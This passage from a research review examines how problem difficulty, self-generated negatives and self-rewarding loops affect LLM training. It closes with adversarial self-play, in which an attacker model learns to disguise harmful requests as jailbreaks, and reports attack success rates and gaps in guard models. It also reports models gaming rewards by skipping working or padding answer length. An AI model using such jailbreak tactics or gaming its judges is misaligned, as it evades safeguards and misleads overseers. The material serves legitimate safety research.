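The rise and fall appeared with all three seeds, but the differences are small. The staged model beat medium-band training by 1.4 points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test questions. It beat the fixed easy-to-hard order by five questions or fewer with two of the seeds. However, the comparison favours the other methods, because their figures are the best test scores at any checkpoint, whereas the researchers picked the staged checkpoint using separate problems.

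The last band admits only problems with both correct and wrong answers, so a lack of mixed groups can't explain the decline there. Accuracy on a held-out set of hard problems also fell by 5 to 7 points, so the model got worse at the kind of problem it was training on. Lopsided advantages may be part of the reason, since GRPO reinforces an answer in this band most strongly when it is the only correct one in its group, even if it was correct by luck.

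Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model family on one benchmark, that the staged version drew on fewer problems, and that eight attempts give a noisy estimate of difficulty. For example, a problem with a true success rate of 50% would fall outside the medium band 29% of the time. They also compared whole procedures, so the staged model's advantage could come from its early training on easy problems.

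Keeping difficulty estimates up to date mattered less than one might expect. The fixed easy-to-hard order beat both plain GRPO and medium-band training, even though it relied on estimates from before training. During a plain GRPO run, only 21% of the problems that started in the medium band were still there at the end.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines hard problems more strictly, as those the starting model failed in all eight attempts. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

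| Starting model | Before training | All problems | Solved at least once | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 30.9% | 37.6% | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.1% | 46.7% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B Instruct | 21.3% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 19.7% |

Training only on the hard problems barely improved the smallest model and made the other two slightly worse. Removing the hard problems gave a gain of at most about one point. This gain is less certain because the study's two figures for training the smallest model on the full data, 37.6% and 36.7%, differ by about as much.

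To find out why hard problems did so little, the researchers trained the smallest model on one problem at a time, using ten problems of each difficulty. The model never earned a reward on three of the ten hard problems, and training on these left its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark within about a point of the original 64%. It solved the other seven by rare luck and eventually learned to get the reward on them. Training on four of these seven raised its accuracy by 2 to 7 points, but training on the other three lowered it, in the worst case to 48%.

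In one harmful case, the model earned the reward on a geometry problem by writing only the final number. After 58 training steps, it had learned to skip the working. Its average answer on the benchmarks had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy had dropped on several of them.

Some answer keys were also wrong. One question asked how much a man spent on pills over 14 days. The correct answer was $574, but the key gave $41, the cost for a single day. A model therefore gets no reward for the correct answer and a large reward for answering $41.

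The researchers also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, which separates their internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Training on medium problems strengthened features linked to drawing conclusions and verifying steps. Training on hard problems weakened many reasoning features and often strengthened superficial ones, such as the letters that label points in geometry. These interpretations are partly subjective, but they fit the idea that models develop narrow habits when they are rewarded for lucky answers.

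Hard problems became more useful when the researchers rewrote them to give the final answer and ask for one of the numbers in the original question. Training on these versions brought the smallest model's average to 36.9%, close to its result with the full data. The mathematics was the same, but the model could now find correct answers often enough to learn from them.

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They trained models on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of a set of problems, or on a random tenth, each for the same number of steps. The table shows the gains on GSM8K in percentage points.

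| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest tenth of problems gave the best results every time, though its lead over a random tenth was only 1 to 5 points. It probably led because hard problems kept producing mixed groups for longer. On Qwen3 4B, groups were mixed in 34% of training steps with the hardest problems and 4% with the easiest. Across models and tasks, the share of steps with mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement.

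Pikus and colleagues also claim that training on hard problems improves performance outside the training distribution, but their evidence is very weak. They gave Qwen3 4B eight attempts at each of 15 questions from the 2025 AIME competition. The original model solved five questions at least once, the version trained on the hardest problems solved six, and the version trained on the middle tenth solved four. A gain of one question over the original model could easily be chance.

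### What counts as hard

The three studies use "hard" for different success rates:

| Study | Hard problems | When the researchers measured difficulty | Result of training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1 to 3 correct out of 8 | Throughout training | Accuracy fell by 1.9 points |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | 0 correct out of 8 | Before training | Little gain or a small loss |
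| Pikus and colleagues | The tenth with the lowest success rates, from 5 or 10 attempts | Before training | Largest gain |

Pikus and colleagues define difficulty relative to the other problems, so their hardest tenth can include problems that the model sometimes solves. They also used only five attempts per problem on GSM8K. A problem with a true success rate of 10% has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts, but only a 43% chance of failing all of eight. GSM8K contains school mathematics, whereas the stricter study trained on competition problems.

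In a second experiment, Pikus and colleagues counted a problem as hard if the starting model solved it less than 25% of the time. Qwen3 4B reached 84% accuracy after training on these GSM8K problems, compared with 68% after training on the same number of easier ones. But this definition includes problems that the model solves 20% of the time, and eight attempts at such a problem will include both successes and failures 83% of the time. Many of these hard problems would count as solvable in the stricter study.

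The results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Problems that the model often fails but can solve within a handful of attempts tend to be useful, while problems it almost never solves are unreliable. This does not explain why Li and colleagues' model got worse when trained on problems it solved in 1 to 3 of 8 attempts, since Pikus and colleagues would expect many of those to help. The model had already gone through four training stages by then, which may have changed what it could still learn from them.

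### The case that order hardly matters

Choosing which problems to use is a separate decision from choosing their order. Gao and colleagues made this distinction for preference pairs, where leaving out hard pairs mattered much more than sorting the easy ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that order matters little for reasoning problems too.

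The problems were synthetic, and their difficulty depended on the structure of the solution. Some were arithmetic word problems that required a chain of steps or a sum of many quantities. Others were logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The models trained on the simpler problems, and the tests included harder ones of the same kind. For example, the training chains had 1 to 5 steps, and the harder test chains had 6 to 18.

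Mordig and colleagues compared five schedules:

- Random sampling from all difficulty levels.
- One level at a time, from easy to hard.
- One level at a time, from hard to easy.
- A pool that starts with the easiest level and adds harder ones.
- A pool that starts with the hardest level and adds easier ones.

Every schedule had the same number of updates. The researchers tested models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters and three training methods: GRPO, an older reinforcement learning method called PPO, and supervised training on worked solutions. No schedule consistently beat random sampling. The table shows GRPO results on chains of at least 11 steps, more than twice as long as any in training.

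| Model | Before training | Random order | One level at a time, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training made a large difference to some models, but the order of the problems changed accuracy by at most two points. This held even when a model almost always failed many of the training problems at first. On sums of seven to ten quantities, Llama 3.2 1B started at 10% accuracy or less, and both schedules raised it to at least 94%.

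One possible reason order made no difference is that GRPO already creates a rough curriculum from a random mixture. At first, most groups of sampled answers to hard problems are all wrong and contribute little to training. As the model learns from easier problems, more of these groups contain both right and wrong answers. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because supervised training has no such mechanism and its results did not depend on order either.

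Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic problems lack the ambiguity of ordinary language and that larger models might respond differently. A curriculum might also speed up learning without changing the final result, but they would not have seen this because they fixed the training length. They didn't test schedules that adapt to the model's performance, so their results don't contradict Bae and colleagues' filtering experiments.

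Other studies suggest that order can affect which problems a model becomes good at, even when its average performance barely changes. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained models on logical reasoning in three blocks. Training from easy to hard favoured performance on hard problems, and the reverse order favoured easy ones, but a uniform mixture did better overall than either. Replaying some earlier problems during later blocks helped most on easier problems. As with Lin and colleagues' reward models, the material used last in training may have the most influence.

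*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that order can matter. It compares an easy-to-hard schedule with a fixed mixture containing the same total amount of each difficulty. The two had similar overall averages, but the mixture lacked the schedule's gains on the hardest problems. Reversing the schedule often made performance worse. Unlike the growing-pool experiments in safety training, this comparison controls for how often the model sees easy and hard examples.

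These findings seem to conflict with those of Mordig and colleagues, who looked specifically at harder problems and found no benefit from an easy-to-hard order. Within each of their tasks, all the problems follow the same few rules, so practising at one level may teach most of the skills used at the others. The order may matter more where hard problems require new skills.

### How far gains spread across difficulty levels

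Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that training at one difficulty usually does not improve performance at every other, so trainers still need to consider difficulty. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of more than 4,000 language models per dataset, using the same one-parameter model that examiners use. They then divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

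Models usually improved most at difficulty levels near the one they were trained on. As the gap between training and test difficulty grew, the gains shrank, and some models fell below their original accuracy. On one set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones. A model that does well on difficult benchmarks may therefore have become less reliable on simple requests.

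However, Kordi and colleagues used supervised training, which can have different effects from reinforcement learning. Mordig and colleagues found that supervised training sometimes reduced accuracy on harder unseen problems, while reinforcement learning generally improved it. Training with GRPO on chains of up to five steps raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on chains of 11 or more from 44% to 87%. Kordi and colleagues' training sets were also small. A tenth of the GSM8K test set is about 130 questions, and the models went through them five times, which makes overfitting likely.

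Kordi and colleagues note that they didn't test mixtures of levels or adaptive schedules, that all their datasets are in English, and that some questions may have been in the models' training data. Their results are a good reason to test at every difficulty level, but they don't show that reinforcement learning or preference training would generalise as poorly.

### What does not carry over to preferences

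These experiments rely on answers that a program can check. If a model fails a mathematics problem on all eight attempts, every reward is zero and correctness gives GRPO no training signal. But a preference judge comparing two bad answers will usually still pick one, and DPO then trains the model to favor it. Preference training therefore has no automatic safeguard against prompts that are too hard for the model.

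Replacing the program with a reward model that gives graded scores doesn't restore this safeguard. Suppose four answers score 7.0 and four score 7.1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 2 and 9. A trivial difference, or an error by the reward model, produces as strong a signal as a large difference in quality.

Filtering by the spread of scores has a similar weakness. Bae and colleagues extend their theory to graded rewards and show that, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the divergence is exactly the variance divided by 2β². But if a judge's errors are independent of the answers' true quality, then

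$$\text{variance of scores} = \text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of errors}$$

A filter that selects prompts with a wide spread of scores will keep those whose answers really differ, but also those whose answers the judge scores inconsistently. Scoring each answer several times would help identify random errors, but not a consistent bias towards, say, long answers.

An answer key, including any errors in it, also stays the same throughout training, so a rise in the success rate always means that the model matches the key more often. A judge, however, may become less reliable as the model's answers move away from those the judge learned to assess. If the model judges its own answers, its standards can change along with its behaviour. Prompts may then appear to get easier because the judge has become more lenient, and a curriculum that follows the judge's scores would raise the difficulty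 too soon.

Some alignment problems fall between these two cases. If a user suggests a false answer to a factual question, a program can check whether the model still gives the true one. Trainers could measure how often the model resists the suggestion and choose prompts accordingly. They would still need a judge for the rest of the behaviour, such as politeness, because a model could pass the factual check while becoming needlessly blunt.

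## Whether self-generated negatives stay useful round after round

In a preference loop, the rejected answers improve along with the model that writes them. How long they stay useful depends on where the chosen answers come from. If the chosen answers come from a fixed dataset, the rejected ones can catch up with them in quality. If the model writes both, they improve together and may converge.

### Self-play fine-tuning

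Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, the best-known method with fixed chosen answers. It starts from a model that has already had supervised training on a set of prompts and good answers. Each round then works as follows:

1. The current model writes an answer to each prompt.
2. The dataset's answer becomes the chosen one and the model's answer the rejected one.
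3. A new model trains on these pairs with a loss like DPO's. The reference is the model that wrote the rejected answers.
4. The new model writes the rejected answers for the next round.

No judge compares the answers, so SPIN relies on the dataset's answers being better than the model's. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset's answers as human, although OpenAI's models wrote the ones used in their experiment. Over four rounds with 50,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1.0 combined.

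Training for more epochs on the first round's pairs did not match the second round's result, which suggests that fresh negatives helped. But the second round also had twice as many pairs, because it kept the old ones.

### When the two answers become indistinguishable

Suppose the model has caught up completely and gives every answer the same probability as the dataset does. For any pair with answer A chosen and B rejected, the reverse pair is then equally likely. The log-ratio gap Δ therefore averages zero for any policy that training might move to. If the loss ℓ is convex, its average can't be lower than its value at the average gap:

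$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\beta\Delta)\right] \;\ge\; \ell\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\right) = \ell(0)$$

The current policy already reaches this minimum, because its gap is zero on every pair. The logistic loss in DPO and SPIN is strictly convex, so any policy that makes some answers more probable and others less has a higher average loss. With a linear loss such as ℓ(z) = 1 − z, the average is 1 for every policy, so the loss does not favor the current policy over any other.

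Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the current policy is optimal if it matches the dataset, and that otherwise some value of β allows a better one. Self-generated negatives therefore stop providing a training signal when they are as hard as possible to tell from the dataset's responses.

Individual pairs still update the model at this point. The reference has just been reset, so every pair has a weight of 0.50, and two different answers have different gradients. These updates cancel on average, but not exactly in a finite sample, so the model can drift in response to chance differences between the two sets of answers.

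The negatives do less than one might expect even in early rounds. At the start of a round, the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the model being trained, and their average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

On average, the first update points in the same direction as supervised training on the chosen answers. The rejected answers begin to matter only after the model has changed. Chen and colleagues found that further supervised training added less than a point, which suggests that the rejected answers do matter at that stage.

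Their theory also shows how a round can overshoot. If training reaches the optimum of the logistic loss, the next model satisfies

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Apart from a constant, each round multiplies the log of π_t/π_data by 1 − 1/β. At β = 5, this log ratio shrinks by a fifth each round. At β = 0.1, the factor is −9, so an answer the model gave twice as often as the dataset did would become about 500 times too rare after one round, relative to other answers. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but the formula shows why SPIN needs light training at small β. Chen and colleagues recommend raising β as the model approaches its target.

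### Near-duplicates in spreadsheet formulas

Spreadsheet formulas offer a way to see what the negatives look like in later rounds, because a program can run each one and check the result. Xie (2026), in *Formula SPIN*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to turn requests into formulas. The method, FormulaSPIN, drops any generated formula that is identical to the correct one or fails to run. Formulas with the wrong result get full weight as negatives, and those with the right result in a different form get a weight of at most 0.25. Xie's figures imply the following mix of generated formulas:

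| Round | Identical to the correct formula | Right result, different form | Wrong result | Fails to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 73.8% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 12.2% | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 76.1% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 1.8% |

The share of test formulas that exactly matched the correct one rose from 68.2% to 74.9% over the four rounds. The improvement carried over to an out-of-distribution test of real spreadsheets from company emails and an online forum, where the share rose from 63.4% to 69.1%. It then stayed flat on that test, at 68.9% and 69.2% in two further rounds.

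Plain SPIN did worse on the same task, peaking at 71.9% in the second round and falling to 70.6% by the fourth. Xie attributes the difference to formulas that differ in form but give the same result. For example, SUM(A1:A5) may be the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another, with A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 chosen instead. The first pair then trains the model toward SUM(A1:A5) and the second trains it away. Dropping identical formulas can't explain the difference, because the gradients of two identical answers cancel and the pair has no effect on training. FormulaSPIN also removes formulas that fail to run, so its advantage may have more than one cause.

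Xie describes the changing weight on equivalent formulas as a curriculum that moves from correctness to style. Based on the counts in the table, the weight would have risen only from about 0.13 to 0.14. The changing weight gave 74.9% on the main test and a fixed weight of 0.10 gave 72.3%, a surprisingly large difference for such a small change.

The usable share fell only from 24% to 22%, so a shortage of negatives doesn't explain the plateau either. Xie also cut the learning rate to a fifth in the fourth round and raised β from 0.1 to 5, which probably limited how much the model could still change.

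### Raising the difficulty of the prompts as well

In SPIN the prompts stay the same and only the negatives get harder. *ULTRAIF* (An, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) made the prompts harder too. It trained a model to add constraints to ordinary requests, such as writing in Shakespeare's tone, and to write a question for each constraint that checks whether an answer meets it. A larger model used these questions to sort answers into chosen and rejected. Each of the three DPO rounds used more complex instructions than the last and reset the reference model.

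The table shows scores on three tests of following instructions:

| Stage | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 54.0 | 22.3 | 42.2 |
| Round 1 | 55.5 | 24.4 | 42.2 |
| Round 2 | 55.1 | 26.3 | 47.2 |
| Round 3 | 56.8 | 26.1 | 45.7 |
| Round 3 with a different loss | 58.2 | 26.6 | 49.5 |

The third round lowered two of the three scores, though the Multi-IF score fell only slightly. An and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO's loss rather than to the harder instructions. In that round, the chosen and rejected answers both became less probable than under the reference model, an effect called likelihood displacement. When they switched to a loss that also rewards raising the chosen answer's probability, regardless of the rejected answer's, all three scores recovered.

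This shows that the model could still learn from the hardest instructions. But no run held complexity constant for three rounds, so harder instructions may have helped cause the displacement.

### Adding the first model's answers

In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran SPIN for five rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that its gains did not last. Its average score on ten benchmarks was 40.1 after the first round, then 39.8, 41.1, 40.9 and 40.6. They argue that once the two answers in a pair are identical, the loss is constant and any policy is optimal.

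That is true when the two answers in a pair match word for word, but if they only come from the same distribution, the logistic loss still favours the current policy, as the inequality above shows. The measured decline also looks more like a trade-off than a loss of direction. Between the third and fifth rounds, the model's IFEval score rose from 14.5 to 22.9, while its MMLU score fell from 57.7 to 53.6.

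An alternative, T-SPIN, adds a third answer to each prompt, written by the initial model before the first round. Training favours the dataset's answer over the latest model's, and the latest model's over the initial model's. The latest model's answers stay easy to tell apart from the initial model's even when they have become nearly impossible to tell apart from the dataset's. T-SPIN also doesn't use a reference model.

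T-SPIN's average score rose in every round, from 39.8 to 43.5. A version without the initial model's answers reached 41.8, so those answers added 1.7 points, nearly half of them from IFEval. The version without them dipped slightly in the second round but otherwise held steady or improved, so part of the stability may come from removing the reference.

The extra comparison has two drawbacks. It keeps pushing the model away from its initial answers even after the model matches the dataset, so T-SPIN loses SPIN's natural stopping point. It also relies on the latest answer being better than the initial one, so if a round makes the model worse, the next round reinforces the damage.

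### Vanishing contrast in self-rewarding models

The problem for a self-rewarding model, which has no fixed dataset to catch up with, is that the score gap between its best and worst answers shrinks. Wang and colleagues measured a ninefold decrease.

The model's chat performance kept improving as the gap shrank. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% before training to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% after successive rounds. Outside the training distribution, progress stopped sooner, which the win rate alone would not show. Scores on tests of science questions (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and programming (HumanEval) barely changed after the second round, and school mathematics gained less than half a point.

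To restore the contrast, their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes answers from three points in time:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the 14, which can come from either model.
3. A temporary copy of the model trains on these pairs and writes seven more answers. If its best answer scores higher than the chosen one, it replaces it.
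4. The current model trains on the improved pairs.

Two rounds of the full method take about as much computing as four ordinary rounds, and they raised the length-controlled win rate to 27.9%. Four rounds with the older rejected answers but without the temporary model reached 25.7%, so most of the gain over ordinary self-rewarding came from bringing back weaker negatives. The full method also scored higher on all four tests outside the training distribution, though its lead in programming was about four problems out of 164.

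### User complaints as negatives

Answers that real users complained about are another source of lasting negatives. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of about 89,000 conversations with ChatGPT, in which 12% showed dissatisfaction and only 5% satisfaction. In every round, the method keeps the reply that drew the complaint as the rejected answer, and the current model writes a new chosen answer after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve.

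DRIFT was compared with SPIN and iterative DPO on Qwen2.5 7B, using about 4,000 pairs per round. SPIN's chosen answers were replies that had satisfied users. In iterative DPO, the model wrote both answers but saw the user's complaint only when writing the chosen one. The table shows scores on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users.

| Method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
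|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.7 | 42.9 | 37.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.7 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| DRIFT | 48.7 | 51.1 | 51.1 |

In a longer comparison, DRIFT peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth, while the other two methods peaked in the first round and then declined.

Vanishing contrast probably didn't cause SPIN's 11-point drop over two rounds, since a weak signal should slow progress rather than reverse it. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the fixed chosen answers had become stale. Or those answers may have been worse than the model's own from the start, in which case each round trained the model to prefer the worse answer. DRIFT has the opposite weakness, because its chosen answers are fresh but nobody checks that each one is better than the answer that drew the complaint.

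The DRIFT paper also offers a proof that the method's training signal doesn't vanish. The proof assumes that a lasting share of pairs keep both a substantial weight and a real difference in quality. That is plausible for answers bad enough to draw complaints, but it is close to assuming the conclusion.

### What easier negatives imply for schedules

Three of these remedies make negatives easier again. Temporal Self-Rewarding and T-SPIN reuse the initial model's answers, and DRIFT reuses replies that users had already rejected. FormulaSPIN similarly reduces the weight of the formulas closest to the chosen one. UltraIF, by contrast, changed the loss and left the data as difficult as before.

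This is a problem for schedules that only move towards harder pairs. Pairs already get harder in an iterative loop, and a schedule that also selects for small quality margins speeds up the loss of contrast. The results fit better with Bengio and colleagues' original definition of a curriculum, which keeps the easy examples as it adds hard ones. The results aren't evidence against harder prompts, because a trainer can pair a weak answer with a strong one on any prompt.

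Easy negatives have limits too. If the reference stays fixed, their weight falls as the model learns to avoid them. They can't teach a distinction they don't contain, like the one between the two cautious medication replies discussed earlier. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from tests of general ability and everyday helpfulness, which would rarely reveal that a model had failed to learn such a distinction.

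### What the theoretical guarantees cover

Some recent theory appears to support self-rewarding training without any such remedy. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds, and that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per round.

Their model does not judge answers by reading them, as self-rewarding models usually do. Its reward for an answer is the log of the probability that it already gives that answer. Putting this reward into Rafailov and colleagues' formula, with the current model as the reference, gives the ideal update:

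$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Each round raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales, so likely answers become more likely. The table shows this for an invented question with β = 1, where the model's most likely answer is a common mistake.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
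|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the common mistake | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Probability of another wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Chance that two sampled answers differ | 62% | 50% | 24% | 3% |

Fu and colleagues count a model as failing when it gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. By that definition, the model in the table fails at the start and succeeds from the first round, even though it is growing more confident in a wrong answer. The guarantee covers confidence and consistency, so it implies better answers only where the model's most likely answer is already right, which may often be the case for a capable model.

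The last row shows vanishing contrast from another angle. As the training succeeds in this sense, fewer and fewer pairs contain two different answers.

The proofs also assume that the network can represent the ideal updated model, that the model's top answer keeps at least some minimum probability on every prompt in every round, and that this answer stays ahead of the runner-up by a fixed margin. The minimum probability is hard to meet for long answers. A 200-token answer whose every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability below one in a billion. Fu and colleagues themselves show that a single update from such an unsure model can't be reliable without an enormous number of samples.

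Other theory is less encouraging about training on a model's own samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method that trains against a general preference judge. It constructs a case where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with 1/β, because the model almost never writes the answers it would learn from. This is a worst case, but it shows that new rounds don't necessarily bring new information. The paper's remedy is to pair an answer from an earlier model with one from a second model that searches for poorly covered answers.

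### Judge error and over-optimisation

The judge also becomes less reliable as the answers converge. If a reward difference of 3 shrinks ninefold, as the score gap did in Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding runs, the judge's expected error rate rises from 5% to 42%. Their setup avoids some of these errors by discarding pairs with equal scores, but this leaves fewer pairs to learn from.

A judge's random errors partly cancel over many pairs, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a bonus for length, and the two are uncorrelated. If differences within pairs initially have a standard deviation of 3 for quality and 1 for the length bonus, length accounts for 10% of the variance in the score differences. If the standard deviation for quality then falls to 1/3 while that for the length bonus stays the same, length accounts for 90%. Training on the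 judge's labels would then mostly make the model write longer answers, even though the judge hasn't changed.

Over-optimisation means that the score used in training keeps rising while real quality falls. The judge experiments by Wang and colleagues contain a possible instance. They replaced the self-judging model with AutoJ-13B, a separate judge that stayed fixed throughout, and recorded both kinds of AlpacaEval 2 win rate:

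| Method | Round | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 3 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | 1 | 31.3% | 26.6% |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | 2 | 35.4% | 19.9% |

With both methods, the raw rate rose in the final round while the length-controlled rate fell, which suggests the models learned to write longer answers rather than better ones. Restoring the contrast between answers did not prevent this, and the length-controlled rate fell more with Temporal Self-Rewarding.

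When the model judged itself under Temporal Self-Rewarding, both rates rose together rather than splitting. Even so, ordinary self-rewarding reached higher peaks on both measures under the outside judge, so a trainer who stopped at the right round would have done better with the ordinary method.

Wang, Li and colleagues report another decline that could be due to over-optimisation. When a small reward model ranked pairs of self-written answers to UltraFeedback prompts, iterative DPO lowered Qwen2.5 14B's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 33.3% and then 28.5%. The length-controlled rate fell less, from 43.6% to 40.5%, and the WildBench score hardly changed. Wang, Li and colleagues don't investigate the cause. To confirm over-optimisation, they would need to show that the reward model's scores kept rising as the win rate fell.

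Errors can also compound from round to round, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' runs with flipped labels. Better filtering helps, and it seems to matter more as prompts get harder. An and colleagues found that supervised training on unfiltered answers lowered scores by 3 to 5 points, and that the drop grew as they added constraints to the instructions.

A trainer can check for these problems by scoring each round's answers with the training judge and a second judge not used in training. If the two scores start to diverge, the pairs have probably become too close for the training judge to rank reliably, and wider-margin pairs or a better judge would help more than another round.

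## Whether the fixes reach new failures and survive later training

A preference pair can be hard because its two answers are nearly alike, or because its prompt makes the model misbehave. Training loses contrast as the answers become alike, which happens in SPIN when the model catches up with its dataset. A prompt that makes the model misbehave can instead increase contrast, because the model may refuse it in one sample and comply fully in the next, making the two answers easy to tell apart.

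If a model complies with a harmful request with probability p and otherwise refuses, two sampled answers will contain one refusal and one harmful answer with probability 2p(1 − p). For a plainly worded request that succeeds 1% of the time, this is about 2%. Almost all the other pairs contain two refusals, the kind that made models less safe in Razin and colleagues' experiment. For a disguised request that succeeds 30% of the time, the probability is 42%. Searching for prompts that still work therefore makes the data harder and produces more pairs with both a refusal and a harmful answer. But the model could still learn to recognise only the disguises it trained on, not harmful requests in general.

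### How adversarial self-play works

In adversarial self-play, one model (the attacker) searches for prompts that make another (the defender) misbehave, while the defender learns to resist. Prompts that no longer work stop earning the attacker a reward, so it has to find new ones. Difficulty therefore rises with the defender's ability without a hand-written schedule.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced a version called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles:

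1. The attacker receives either a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it, and rewrites it.
2. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
3. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the defender for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It rewards the attacker for the opposite outcomes.

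The harmless requests are essential, because without them the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender can always earn a reward of zero with a plain refusal, so its equilibrium reward can't be negative. If any prompt produced a negative reward, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this point, and "safe" means only that the judge's score is not negative.

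The defender never learns to correct a failure that the judge misses, because the attacker gets no reward for finding it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe and often serve as judges. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of 145 newly written ones. However, Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam's gains held up when other judges scored the answers, which is evidence against simple overfitting to one judge.

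*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge alongside the other two models, using labels from a majority vote of several expert models. Over ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on its 14-billion-parameter defender fell, with some fluctuation, from 31.5% to 4.6% on the JailBreakBench test.

### Learning attackers compared with fixed attacks

To find out whether rising difficulty helps, researchers need to compare a defender trained against a learning attacker to one trained on fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5 14B. Both defenders were also trained to imitate the original model's ordinary answers, to preserve their conversational ability. The table shows attack success rates on four collections of disguised harmful requests.

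| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% |
| Fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Learning attacker | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% |

Training against the learning attacker produced a better defender on three collections and made no difference on DAN. More than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked, even though the training requests came from the same source. Without the imitation step, self-play had a larger lead on WildJailbreak, with 27.2% of prompts working compared with 51.4%. However, self-play used about 50% more training samples in that comparison, which may explain part of the lead.

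The learning attacker also supplied more varied prompts. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its prompts used a single tactic out of 35 known ones. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A difference in results between learning and fixed attackers could therefore come from the variety of the prompts as well as their difficulty.

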